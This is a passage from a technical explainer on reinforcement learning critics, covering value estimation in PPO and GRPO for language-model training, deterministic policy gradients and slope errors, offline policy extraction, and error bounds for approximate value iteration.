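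The same critics had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values, so a perfect critic scores 1. Like a rank correlation across states, it can be high for a critic that only separates easy problems from hard ones. Suppose half the problems have an average value of 0.9 and half 0.1, and values within each answer have a standard deviation of 0.1 around that average. A critic that gives every position its problem's average has an explained variance of 0.16/0.17 = 0.94, although it can't distinguish between steps of the same answer.

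The State Value Estimation Benchmark, which Chen, Dong and colleagues published in May 2026, compares the critic with GRPO's group average. For the main test, they froze a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained a critic on its answers, and measured the mean absolute error on about 5,000 partial answers to 1,000 mathematics problems.

| Estimate | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Group average of 40 answers | 0.164 |
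| Critic on new answers, λ = 1 | 0.161 |
| Critic on new answers, λ = 0.95 | 0.169 |
| Critic on answers from its training, λ = 1 | 0.152 |
| Critic on answers from its training, λ = 0.95 | 0.158 |

On new answers, the critic was no more accurate than the average, and most of its estimates were close to the average. The references came from only 20 continuations, and the resulting noise inflates all five errors. The noise affects every method alike, so the comparison is sound, but the table doesn't show the critic's absolute accuracy.

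The group average was also more accurate in this test than it would be in training, because it used 40 answers. Its standard error is 0.08 when the true probability is 1/2, compared with 0.19 for an average of the seven other answers in a typical group of eight. The critic therefore estimates the prompt's value better than it appears to, but its estimates of how that value changes during the answer are poor.

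Wang, Li and colleagues tested those changes in October 2026. At each of five points in training an 8-billion-parameter model, they took eight answers to each of 64 training prompts and sampled 128 continuations at nine positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through each answer. This gives 4,096 intervals between neighbouring positions at each point in training. They counted how often the critic's change in value had the same sign as the change measured from the continuations, leaving out intervals where the measured change was exactly zero. The signs matched 50.34% of the time at the first point and 45.91% at the last. In the example above, the critic predicted a rise of 0.036 where the value fell by 0.992.

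An exact critic would not score 100% on this test, because the sign of a small measured change is mostly noise. If all the changes were pure noise, about a third would exceed one standard error. Among the non-zero changes, 60% exceeded it at the first point and 67% at the last. If every interval contained either pure noise or a change much larger than the noise, an exact critic would agree with 71% of the measured signs at the first point and 76% at the last. The critic's scores are far below that.

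The fall below 50% is harder to interpret. Under the model's own policy, the expected change in value is zero, but many small rises can balance a few large drops. A critic whose estimates drift steadily in one direction can therefore score above or below 50% without tracking the actual changes in value. The test also counts a rise of 0.02 as heavily as a drop of 0.99.

### Why the critic's values stay flat

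Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found the same weakness with 128 to 256 continuations per position. The critic's changes clustered near zero even where the references changed sharply. They call this value flattening and trace it partly to the training target. If v_t is the critic's value at position t and v̄ is its average over an answer of T tokens, then

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)².

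The last term penalises any variation in the critic's values within the answer. The identity is correct, but with enough answers passing through each state, the critic's loss is still smallest at the true values, not at flat ones. In practice almost every long partial answer is unique, so the critic is trained on one outcome for each and must learn from other texts that some mistakes matter. The penalty matters because this generalisation is hard.

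Their second cause is that neighbouring positions share nearly all of their text, so training on them changes the critic's parameters in nearly the same direction. Thousands of positions from one answer therefore provide much less information than thousands of unrelated positions would.

### How a better critic can help at λ = 1

As the previous section showed, a critic's errors at λ = 1 add noise to the gradient but no bias. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) makes the same point for language models. A better critic should therefore help only by reducing noise.

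How much noise it removes depends on the state. If the true probability of success is p and the critic is off by e, the mean square of the weight R − V̂ is

p(1−p) + e².

When the true chance of success is p = 0.5, a critic error of 0.16 raises a token's mean squared weight from 0.25 to 0.276, about 10%. A perfect critic would help little here, because most of the noise comes from the unknown outcome. At p = 0.99, the same error raises the mean squared weight from 0.0099 to 0.0355, more than tripling it. The critic's accuracy therefore matters most once the outcome is nearly settled. After a fatal mistake, every later token should have a weight near zero, but a critic that still estimates 0.5 gives each one −0.5. The contributions of these tokens to the gradient cancel over many answers, but they add noise to any one batch.

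Venkatraman and colleagues tested the effect of variance directly by giving a critic information that the model being trained could not see, such as the correct answer, while keeping λ at 1. This is valid as long as the information doesn't depend on the token being judged, so the critic can see a reference solution but not the later text of the model's own answer. In four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, the informed critic explained more of the variance in rewards than an ordinary one and produced a better policy. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the informed critic only had to compare the partial grid with the solution and the ordinary critic did worse than the group average. Variance can thus make a considerable difference, although each result comes from only two or three training runs.

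*VinePPO* does more than improve the baseline, so its gains have a different explanation. It samples K continuations from the point before each step and K from the point after it, and uses the difference between their average rewards as the advantage, with no learned critic. The estimate doesn't use the outcome of the original answer, which removes that source of noise. If the probability of success is 1/2 at both ends of the step, the variance of this estimate is 2 × 0.25/K, or 0.056 at the default K = 9, against 0.25 for R minus an exact value. The estimate is unbiased for any K, but its variance would be 0.5 with K = 1, so the reduction in variance depends on having several continuations.

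PPO also departs from the plain policy gradient by reusing each batch and by no longer pushing a token's probability once the ratio of new to old probability has moved about 20% in the favoured direction. The critic's errors cancel only when averaged over all the tokens the model might have chosen, and this limit removes some terms from that average. These errors could therefore bias PPO's updates even at λ = 1, but the size of this effect is unclear.

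### A small gain in direction and a large gain in scores

Wang, Li and colleagues built a critic, TPPO, to follow changes in value. By Bayes' rule, adding a token changes the log-odds of success, log(V/(1−V)), by the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability in successful continuations to its probability in failed ones. If the value is 0.5 and a token is three times as likely in successful continuations, the new value is 0.75. TPPO outputs the change in log-odds at each position, adds up the changes so far and converts the sum into a probability. It learns from the same final rewards as PPO's critic, with no extra continuations.

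With the actor frozen, TPPO's critic matched the direction of the measured changes 52.71% of the time, against 50.70% for a standard critic with the same loss function. For changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.94% and 51.14%. Yet in full training runs, the average score on seven mathematics tests rose by 7.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

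These numbers aren't on the same scale. By the rough estimate above, an exact critic would score about 75% in the direction test, so a gain of two to three points is about a tenth of what is possible. A small improvement can also compound over hundreds of updates. During training, when each critic evaluated its own model's answers, TPPO's lead in direction accuracy grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 points.

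Direction accuracy is unlikely to be the main cause of the gain, however. The researchers also trained PPO's ordinary critic with a cross-entropy loss, which treats the value as a predicted probability. This improved the trained model's scores, although direction accuracy rose only from 50.51% to 50.70%, well within the margin of error. TPPO's cumulative critic with the old squared-error loss did worse than all the other versions. The full gain therefore needed both changes, and at least part of it came without a measurable improvement in direction accuracy. At λ = 1, the noise depends on the size of the critic's errors, and TPPO's values were closer to the references at every position tested.

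The paper also compares the sign of R − V̂ with the sign of R minus the reference value, and TPPO's agreement was up to 20 points higher than PPO's. If V̂ lies between 0 and 1, this doesn't show better credit for individual tokens, because the sign of R − V̂ then depends only on R. R minus the reference value has the same sign unless all 128 continuations ended like the original answer, in which case it is zero and counts as a disagreement. The agreement is then the share of positions from which at least one continuation ended differently. The paper's counts of intervals with a non-zero measured change fit this explanation closely.

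| Actor updates | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPPO's lead in sign agreement (points) | 1.8 | 15.3 | 16.6 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| TPPO's lead in intervals with a non-zero change (points) | 1.9 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 19.8 | 18.9 |

The sign result therefore reflects the answers more than the critics. The outcome stayed undecided for longer with models trained with TPPO, and their choice of tokens stayed more varied during training. The better critic may have helped by preventing noisy updates from narrowing the policy too early, but the extra variety could also be a side effect of better training.

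The size of the gain also depends on the PPO run used for comparison. Li and colleagues trained the same two base models on a different set of mathematics problems and reported an average over the same seven kinds of test. The last column gives the score with each paper's own critic.

| Experiment | Before training | PPO | GRPO | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 18.0 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
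| Li and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 18.0 | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 23.1 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Li and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 23.6 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |

The scores before training agree to within half a point, so the tests are comparable. But with the larger model, ordinary PPO reached 48.5 in one paper and 37.5 in the other, a difference larger than any gain from a new critic. TPPO's 45.9 is 8.4 points above the weaker PPO run but below the stronger one, so its gain partly reflects a weak baseline. In the paper with the stronger baseline, the new critic added only 2.0 points.

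### Dropping the critic, sampling continuations or reshaping it

The argument for dropping the critic is that an ordinary one improves results little. In the four comparisons above, GRPO and PPO are within two points of each other, and GRPO is ahead in three. PPO's critic also roughly doubles the GPU memory needed for training. GRPO's group average needs no training, so it can't be badly fitted early on. But it needs several answers to every prompt, because with a single answer the average equals that answer's own reward and every weight is zero. Waiting for the slowest answer in each group also slows training when answers take a long time. And GRPO gives a correct opening the same credit as a later mistake that makes the answer wrong. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes the failure of PPO-style critics to their limited ability to estimate values, and proposes a stronger, generative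 critic to assign credit to individual parts of an answer.

Sampling continuations gives the most trustworthy values and needs no critic. In *VinePPO*, it lengthened each update from 80 to 380 seconds for the small model and from 312 to 583 for the large one. Training still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of PPO's time for the small model and two thirds for the large one, because it needed far fewer updates. Those answers had at most 1,024 tokens. With 100-token steps and nine continuations per step, a 1,000-token answer needs about 50,000 extra tokens, 50 times its length, while an 8,000-token answer needs about 2.9 million, 365 times its length. The method therefore suits short answers, or long ones if values are estimated at only a few well-chosen positions.

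Chen, Dong and colleagues avoid extra sampling with two methods, Numca and Hista, that reuse the other answers to the same prompt. Numca treats the numbers in a partial answer as markers of progress and averages the final rewards of all answers that contain the same numbers. Hista compares the language model's internal representations of partial answers and averages the rewards of the most similar ones, giving closer matches more weight. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the error on the number-heavy problems was 0.175 for the group average, 0.132 for Numca and 0.142 for Hista. On science questions the errors were 0.215, 0.217 and 0.173, so only Hista improved on the group average.

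Better estimates brought only small gains in training. Adding Hista to DAPO, a successor to GRPO, raised the average score of Qwen2.5 base models by 0.5 to 1.6 points and lowered that of one Qwen3 model by 0.4. Numca includes an answer's own reward in its averages. If no other answer contains the same numbers, the estimate equals R, so using it as a baseline gives a weight of zero. Such a baseline depends on the tokens it is meant to evaluate, so its errors no longer cancel.

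Some methods try to improve PPO by changing its critic without using more compute. TPPO changes what the critic outputs, and *Start Classifying* (2026) trains it to classify values into ranges instead of fitting a single number. SP3O, by Li and colleagues, changes only where the critic learns. It applies the loss at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, with one more position near the end of very long answers. This cut the error in how the critic's value changes within an answer by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three positions. Three random positions scored 36.6, slightly below PPO's 37.6, so using fewer positions isn't enough. That makes sense, because random positions give the same loss on average as all positions.

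A developer who already samples groups can add a critic with little risk. Venkatraman and colleagues propose TETHER, which uses the baseline

(1−ρ) × (average reward of the other answers) + ρ × V̂(s).

Training starts at ρ = 0, and after each batch the program moves ρ towards the value that would have best predicted that batch's rewards. The new ρ is first used on the next batch, because otherwise the baseline would depend on the rewards it is meant to predict. If the other answers average 0.3, the critic estimates 0.6 and ρ = 0.25, the baseline is 0.3 + 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.375. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group average on two, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku.

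They also found that λ = 0.999888 gave better results than λ = 1 on one set of reasoning tasks. At this λ, the advantage estimate for the first token of an 8,192-token answer gives the final reward 40% of its full weight, and the critic's errors in later states have a total weight of 60%. These errors bring back the bias that λ = 1 avoids, so a developer should try this λ only with a critic that has passed a test.

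The first test needs no continuations. The tester computes the mean squared difference between R and V̂ on answers that the critic has not yet trained on, then does the same with the average reward of the other answers in the group in place of V̂. Both results include the same unavoidable p(1−p), so subtracting one from the other estimates the difference in squared value error. If the result is 0.150 for the critic and 0.165 for the group average, the critic's mean squared value error is lower by an estimated 0.015. A critic that fails this test adds more noise than the group average and isn't worth the compute. One that passes may still give nearly the same value at every position in an answer. To check that, the tester can sample 128 continuations at ten positions in each of 64 answers, 81,920 in all, and use their average rewards as reference values. The tester then subtracts each answer's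 average from both the critic's values and the reference values before comparing them.

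## Following the slope of the Q-function when actions are continuous

An agent with a few actions can choose the one with the highest estimated value, but a robot that sets the torque of every joint has infinitely many actions and can't compare them all. A common approach is to train an actor that outputs a single action π(s) in each state. Training moves that action in the direction that increases Q̂, so the update uses only the slope of Q̂ with respect to the action. That slope can be badly wrong even when the values of Q̂ are accurate.

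### The deterministic policy gradient

For an actor of this kind, V^π(s) = Q^π(s,π(s)). Changing the actor's parameters θ changes this value through the current action and through all later ones, so differentiating gives

∇V^π(s) = ∇π(s) × ∂Q^π/∂a + γE[∇V^π(s′)].

Here ∇π(s) is the rate at which the action changes with θ, and ∂Q^π/∂a is the slope of Q^π at a = π(s). Substituting the formula into itself along the policy's path, as for randomised policies, leaves

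∇J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × E[∇π(s) × ∂Q^π/∂a].

This is the deterministic policy gradient theorem, which Silver and colleagues published in 2014. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its successor TD3 apply it with a neural network Q̂ in place of Q^π. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3.

Suppose there is one state, an action a between −1 and 1, a reward of 1 − (a − 0.5)² and γ = 0.99, and the actor's only parameter is the action itself. An actor that outputs 0 earns 0.75 per step and has a value of 75, while the best action, 0.5, has a value of 100. The slope of Q^π at a = 0 is 1, so the gradient of the actor's value is 1/(1 − γ) × 1 = 100. Adding the same error to Q^π at every action does not change this gradient.

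### From slope error to gradient error

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) derive a bound on the gradient error in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*. Subtracting the gradient computed with Q̂ from the true one leaves

1/(1−γ) × E[∇π(s) × (∂Q^π/∂a − ∂Q̂/∂a)].

The length of an average is at most the average length. If L is the largest length that ∇π(s) can have, then

gradient error ≤ L/(1−γ) × E[|∂Q^π/∂a − ∂Q̂/∂a|].

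The average runs over the states that the policy visits, and the error in the values themselves doesn't appear.

In the example, L = 1, and a slope that is 0.1 too low makes the gradient 10 too low. This matters little at a = 0, where the true gradient is 100. But the true slope shrinks as the actor approaches the best action, and the actor stops where the estimated slope is zero, at 0.45. The loss there is 100 × 0.05² = 0.25. More generally, a constant slope error of e leads to a loss of 25e², so an error of 0.4 leads to a loss of 4.

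### Accurate values with wrong slopes

Adding 0.01·sin(1000a) to the exact Q-function changes no value by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by 10·cos(1000a), which is up to ten times the true slope at a = 0. The estimated slope then changes sign about every 0.003 in a, so an actor that starts at 0 and takes small steps stops at the first false peak, a = 0.0017, where the value is 75.2. An agent that searched all actions for the highest estimated value would pick about 0.498 and lose less than 0.001.

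Such an error is possible only if Q̂ can bend sharply. Suppose that the value error is at most ε and that its own slope changes at a rate of at most M. Comparing the error at two points a distance h on either side of an action shows that the slope error is at most ε/h + hM/2. The best choice of h gives

slope error ≤ √(2εM).

With ε = 0.01 and M = 2, the slope error is at most 0.2. For the sine, M = 10,000 and the limit is 14.

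Slopes are also harder than values to learn from data. *Neural Actor-Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic with a penalty on sharp bends in its output as the action varies, and derives bounds on its errors given n samples. If the Q-function has roughly three bounded derivatives, and the state and action together have six variables, the bound on the mean squared error shrinks as n^(−1/2) for values and n^(−1/3) for slopes, ignoring logarithms. Reducing the bound tenfold thus takes 100 times as much data for values and 1,000 times as much for slopes.

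### Training the slope directly

D'Oro and Jaśkowski's method, MAGE, trains the critic to match a target slope. The ordinary target is r + γQ̂(s′,π(s′)), and its slope with respect to the action is

∂r/∂a + γ × ∂s′/∂a × (slope of Q̂(s′,π(s′)) with respect to s′).

The middle factor describes how the action changes the next state. Recorded transitions don't contain this information, so MAGE trains an ensemble of eight neural networks as a model of the environment and differentiates through it. The critic's loss is the size of the slope of the TD error plus λ times the size of the TD error itself, with λ = 0.2 in the main experiments.

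Training on the slope alone (λ = 0) failed on a simulated pendulum. The critic's slopes quickly became close to zero everywhere, and it learned nothing useful afterwards. The test used the pendulum's exact equations, so errors in a learned model can't explain the failure. The researchers suspect that the optimisation gets trapped in a poor local minimum, but they don't know why.

On the pendulum, with a frozen, randomly initialised actor, MAGE's slope error fell steadily, while a critic trained only on values failed to predict the slope at all. Yet such critics often train good policies. One possible reason is that the test measured the size of the difference between the predicted and true slopes, so it also penalised a slope with the right sign but the wrong size.

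On simulated robots, MAGE learned at least as fast over the first 100,000 steps as TD3 and as a version of TD3 that used the same learned model but trained only on values. MAGE took about twice as long to train as that version. Its advantage also seems limited to early learning, because on the half-cheetah it seems to have needed three times as many steps as TD3 to reach TD3's final score. MAGE scored 9,661 after 3 million steps, and the 2018 paper by Fujimoto and colleagues gives TD3's score as 9,637 after 1 million. D'Oro and Jaśkowski report that MAGE needed less than a third of TD3's steps, but they give the same TD3 score, with the same spread, for 10 million steps.

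Randomness in the environment weakens the method. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments*, multiplied the robot's observations by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 in each episode, and MAGE's scores dropped severely on the walker and the humanoid. Their critic learns the whole distribution of returns and slopes. It beat every competitor on three of six robots with this noise, but without the noise it only matched them, including a TD3 trained on values alone.

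Repeated slope updates provably converge if γκ < 1, where κ is larger when the next state and the policy respond more sharply to changes in their inputs. At γ = 0.99, κ must be below about 1.01. If a small change in the action has large physical effects, the only way to meet this condition is to lower γ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training can succeed without it.

### When the reward jumps

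Even an exact critic can have useless slopes. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) tests DDPG in a problem with one state and actions between −1 and 1, where the reward is 1 in a narrow band around a = 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. The true slope is zero everywhere except at the edges of the band, where it doesn't exist. The critic that DDPG learned varied irregularly across actions, so its slopes were mostly noise.

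Their alternative, Soft DDPG, never differentiates the critic. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the actor's output, evaluates Q̂ at the resulting actions, and estimates the slope as the average of

Q̂(s, π(s) + σw) × w/σ,

where w is the standard normal noise. This is the gradient for a randomised policy centred on π(s), and the critic accordingly learns that policy's Q-function.

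Suppose the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and σ = 0.2. The smoothed reward then has a slope of 0.25 towards the band at a = 0, but practically zero slope at a = −0.5, so the method works only when the actor is within a few standard deviations of the band.

Smoothing also makes accurate values sufficient for an accurate slope again. If every value error is at most ε, the error in the smoothed slope is at most 0.8ε/σ, because the average absolute value of w is 0.8. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, this bound is 0.04, whereas the sine above changed the unsmoothed slope by up to 10.

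This method introduces bias because the critic now estimates the value of a policy that acts with noise. Na and Lee's bound on the resulting error assumes that the reward changes smoothly with the action, which a narrow band violates. The method also adds noise to the slope estimates, which comes from the size of the values. With 50 samples per state, a constant Q̂ of 75 produces slope estimates with a standard deviation of 53, although the true slope is zero. Subtracting the samples' average value would remove this noise, but the published update doesn't do so.

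Na and Lee compared Soft DDPG with DDPG on seven simulated robots over five runs. With rewards that change in jumps, Soft DDPG scored higher on six of the seven, for example 79.5 against 12.5 on the walker. With the usual rewards, it scored lower on five, for example 438 against 2,496 on the humanoid. Its largest gain with the usual rewards was on the inverted double pendulum, where DDPG scored only 280. In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues obtained a best average score of 8,370 on that task with a tuned DDPG, so a weak baseline probably explains much of the gain.

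### False peaks and real ones

TD3 uses noise in a more limited way, alongside a pair of critics that limits overestimation. A deterministic actor can settle on a narrow peak that exists only in Q̂, and the value of that peak then enters the targets for earlier states. TD3 therefore computes the target as

y = r + γQ̂(s′, π(s′) + noise),

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is never larger than 0.5. This is target policy smoothing. Over many updates it averages the value over a small neighbourhood of the action, so a narrow peak contributes little. The actor still follows the slope of Q̂, so a false peak in the current state can still trap it.

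Removing the smoothing from TD3 lowered its average score by 28% on the hopper, 12% on the walker, 6% on the half-cheetah and 1% on the ant. Adding only the smoothing to the baseline raised the score on the other three robots but lowered it on the hopper.

The true Q-function can also have several peaks. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*. In some of their robot tasks, only actions inside certain regions have any effect, so the Q-function has several separate peaks and an actor can stop on a low one. They trained an agent with several actors until it performed optimally, then removed all but one actor. Performance fell sharply although the Q-function was the same, so a more accurate critic would not have helped.

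To keep the agent from settling on a low peak of Q̂, SAVO trains several actors in sequence. If the first actor stops on a peak with an estimate of 5, the second climbs max(Q̂(s,a), 5), which is flat wherever Q̂ is below 5. Flat regions have no slope to follow, so each later actor trains on a smooth approximation of this function. The agent then takes whichever proposed action has the highest Q̂. Over seven tasks with ten runs each, SAVO did better than a single actor, several independent actors, and a search that repeatedly sampled actions. On ordinary robot tasks, a single actor did equally well, and extra actors make each decision slower.

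Jain and colleagues removed TD3's target smoothing from SAVO, and putting it back hurt performance. Smoothing helps when nearby actions have similar values, but it hides useful differences when they don't.

### Three ways to read a policy off Q̂

Turning a learned Q-function into a policy is called policy extraction. The method matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Q̂ is unreliable for actions far from the recorded ones, so every method somehow keeps the policy near them.

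| Method | How it works | What Q̂ must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Following the slope | The actor climbs Q̂, with an added reward for imitating recorded actions | The slope near the actor's action |
| Weighted imitation | The actor imitates each recorded action with weight exp(α × estimated advantage) | The advantages of recorded actions |
| Best of N | A model that imitates the data proposes N actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q̂ | The ranking of the proposals |

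The sine error would ruin the first method but barely affect the others. When α = 3, it changes the relative weight of two recorded actions by at most 6%. The action that best-of-N picks is at most 0.02 worse than the best proposal.

Like a greedy policy, best-of-N depends only on how Q̂ orders the actions, as *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. It can make an action at most N times as likely as it was under the imitating model. A larger N selects more strongly for overestimates. If all proposals are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and standard normal, the chosen action's value is overestimated by 1.5 on average for N = 10 and by 2.5 for N = 100.

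Weighted imitation is safe but cautious because it uses only recorded actions. *Digi-Q* (2025), a method for agents that operate devices through text commands, criticises it for staying too close to the data. Digi-Q instead samples N actions and trains the policy to imitate the best one if that action's estimated advantage is positive. This also works for text actions, where the Q-function has no slope to follow.

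Following the slope of the Q-function is harder when the actor builds its action in many small steps, as diffusion models do. *Q-Flow* (2026) explains that the gradient must then pass back through all the steps, and that a one-step approximation limits which actions the policy can represent.

Some recent work uses both slope-following and best-of-N. Jeon and Lee choose between them for each environment. *Value Flows* (2025) uses best-of-N for offline training and slope-following when the agent later collects new experience, because a trained actor makes it easier to adjust how closely the policy imitates the data.

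### Is the Q-function the limit?

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked which step limits the performance of offline methods. They trained a Q-function, then extracted a policy from it with each of the three methods, varying the amount of data for each step separately. They did 15,488 training runs across eight environments. The value learners were SARSA and contrastive RL, which estimate the Q-function of the policy that collected the data, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which approximates Q* using only recorded actions. Some of the average scores follow.

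| Task | Value learner | Weighted imitation | Following the slope | Best of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Ant in a maze, varying goals | IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Ant in a maze, varying goals | Contrastive RL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Ant in a maze, one task | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Ant in a maze, one task | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
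| Robot arm, camera images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

On the walker, replacing weighted imitation with slope-following roughly doubled the score, while changing the value learner moved it by at most 15 points. Slope-following did at least as well as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. The main exception to the wider pattern is the single-task maze, which has long routes and few rewards. No extraction method there could make up for the flaws in SARSA's Q-function.

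Park and colleagues give three reasons why weighted imitation lags behind slope-following. Its actions are always averages of recorded ones, while slope-following can go slightly beyond them. A few recorded actions can dominate training, since a weight of e¹⁰ is about 3,000 times a weight of e². And because every weight is positive, a flexible network trained on little data can copy all the recorded actions, good and bad.

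They recommend always following the slope. However, their comparison makes every method look better than it would with only a fixed dataset, because they tuned the strength of imitation, or N, for each setting using the policy's actual score. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) describes performance as highly sensitive to the strength of imitation. They also didn't measure the error of Q̂ or of its slope, so their finding that better extraction often helps more than a different value learner doesn't show that the Q-functions were accurate.

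The researchers also let trained policies go on learning from fresh experience in six tasks. The actions often moved closer to an expert's on the states that the policies themselves visited, but stayed about as far away on states like those in the dataset. The researchers therefore tried moving each action a small step along the slope of the frozen Q̂ while the agent was running. This takes one line of code and improved the scores on many of eight tasks, so in those tasks the slope contained useful information that the actor had not learned.

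### Testing the slope

A tester with a simulator can check the critic's slope. With the actor and critic frozen, the tester samples states that the actor visits and simulates two actions in each, found by moving the actor's action a distance h up the critic's slope and the same distance down it. The actor chooses all later actions. The first return minus the second, divided by 2h, estimates the true slope in that direction. If the estimate is often negative, the actor's updates are making the policy worse. A sensible h is the distance the actor moves over several updates, because variation in the true Q-function over much shorter distances doesn't matter.

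Dividing by a small h magnifies noise. If a single return has a standard deviation of 1 and h = 0.1, estimating the slope in one state with a standard error of 0.1 takes 5,000 returns per action. Using the same random numbers for both actions often reduces the number needed.

One way to find stuck actors is to compare Q̂ at the actor's action with Q̂ at 100 other actions in the same state, some random and some from the data. If one of them scores clearly higher, simulating both actions shows which is better. If the higher-scoring action is better, the actor is stuck on a low peak, and additional actors or best-of-N selection should help. If it is worse, Q̂ has a false peak, and best-of-N selection would steer the agent towards it.

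## Bounding how errors spread through bootstrapped targets

When a learner builds its targets from its own estimates, errors from one round of training carry into the targets for the next. Errors too small to matter in a single update can therefore grow until they change the policy. How much they grow depends on the discount factor, whether errors from successive rounds add up or cancel, and which states the learner trains on.

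### From fitting error to performance loss

The simplest model of bootstrapped learning is approximate value iteration. Let TQ be the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation with Q in place of Q*. In each round, the learner takes its current estimate Q̂_k, computes the targets TQ̂_k and fits a new function to them:

Q̂_{k+1} = TQ̂_k + e_{k+1}.

The fitting error e_{k+1} includes everything that keeps the new function from matching the exact targets, such as a limited network, a finite sample or unfinished optimisation. In DQN, a round roughly corresponds to the time between two updates of the frozen network that supplies the targets.

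Suppose that the fitting error is at most ε for every state and action in every round, and let D_k be the worst-case value error of Q̂_k against Q*. As in the exact sweeps described earlier, computing the targets multiplies this error by at most γ, so TQ̂_k lies within γD_k of Q*. Adding the fitting error gives

D_{k+1} ≤ γD_k + ε.

After k rounds, D_k is at most γ^k D₀ + (1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1))ε. The first term dies out and the second tends to ε/(1−γ). The one-time greedy bound multiplies this by 2/(1−γ), so in the long run

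performance loss ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)².

At γ = 0.99 the value error can reach 100ε and the loss 20,000ε. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the fitting error would have to be at most 0.00005 everywhere in every round. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) gives the same short proof for state values, with a slightly smaller bound of 2γε/(1−γ)².

### Two corridors

Suppose that an agent enters one of two corridors and then stays in it forever. The first corridor pays 1 per step and the second pays 0.99. At γ = 0.99 they are worth 100 and 99. Each round of training computes

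first ← 1 + 0.99 × first + e₁

second ← 0.99 + 0.99 × second + e₂.

If the fitting errors are the same in every round, the estimates settle at 100 + 100e₁ and 99 + 100e₂.

| Fitting error per round (first, second) | Final estimates | Corridor chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 100, 99 | first |
| −0.0049, +0.0049 | 99.51, 99.49 | first |
| −0.0051, +0.0051 | 99.49, 99.51 | second |
| +0.5, +0.5 | 150, 149 | first |

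Errors of just over 0.005 in opposite directions reverse the choice of action, even though they are only half a percent of the reward for one step. Errors a hundred times larger don't change the choice if they are the same for every action.

If the estimates start at their true values, errors of 0.0051 take 392 rounds to reverse the order. After 100 rounds, the first corridor still leads by 0.35, so checking the ranking then would reveal no mistake.

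Random errors do much less harm than constant ones. If each round adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each estimate, the accumulated noise has standard deviation σ/√(1−γ²), which is 7.1σ at γ = 0.99, whereas a constant error grows a hundredfold. With σ = 0.0051, the order of the actions almost never reverses. With σ = 0.1, the choice is wrong 16% of the time.

The loss from choosing the second corridor is 0.99 at the junction, far below the bound of 102. The estimates are off by about a hundred times the fitting error, but the agent makes its mistake only once, so the second factor of 1/(1−γ) does not apply.

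### When the squared horizon is real

The second factor also disappears when the estimates settle. If Q̂ no longer changes from round to round, its Bellman error is at most ε, and the earlier bound of 2β/(1−γ) on the loss applies with β = ε. More generally, if the last round changed no estimate by more than Δ, the Bellman error is at most ε + γΔ, and

performance loss ≤ 2(ε + γΔ)/(1−γ).

For the corridors, this gives 200 × 0.0051 = 1.02, and the actual loss is 0.99. The loss can grow with the square of the horizon only if the estimates keep changing.

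*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that this can happen, using a chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each state i after the first, the agent can move to state i − 1 with a reward of 0 or stay with a reward of −2ε(γ + γ² + … + γ^(i−1)). The reward in state 1 is 0, so the best policy moves down from every other state and has a value of 0.

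In round k, the fitting error is −ε in state k, +ε in state k+1 and 0 elsewhere. The bootstrapped targets also carry earlier errors one state along the chain per round, so each new error adds to the old ones. After many rounds, the learner undervalues state k and overvalues state k+1 by nearly ε/(1−γ) each. The estimates for moving and staying are then equal in state k+1, so the greedy policy may stay there forever. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this policy loses 125.5 after 100 rounds, and the loss approaches the bound of 198 as training continues. The constant in the bound therefore cannot be improved for value iteration without further assumptions.

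Approximate policy iteration has the same bound. It estimates Q^π for the current policy, switches to the greedy policy for that estimate, and repeats. If the estimate is within ε of Q^π everywhere, each greedy decision falls short of the best one-step improvement by at most 2ε. The performance difference lemma turns this into a shortfall of at most 2ε/(1−γ) for the whole policy. An exact improvement step would multiply the loss L by at most γ, so

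L_{k+1} ≤ γL_k + 2ε/(1−γ),
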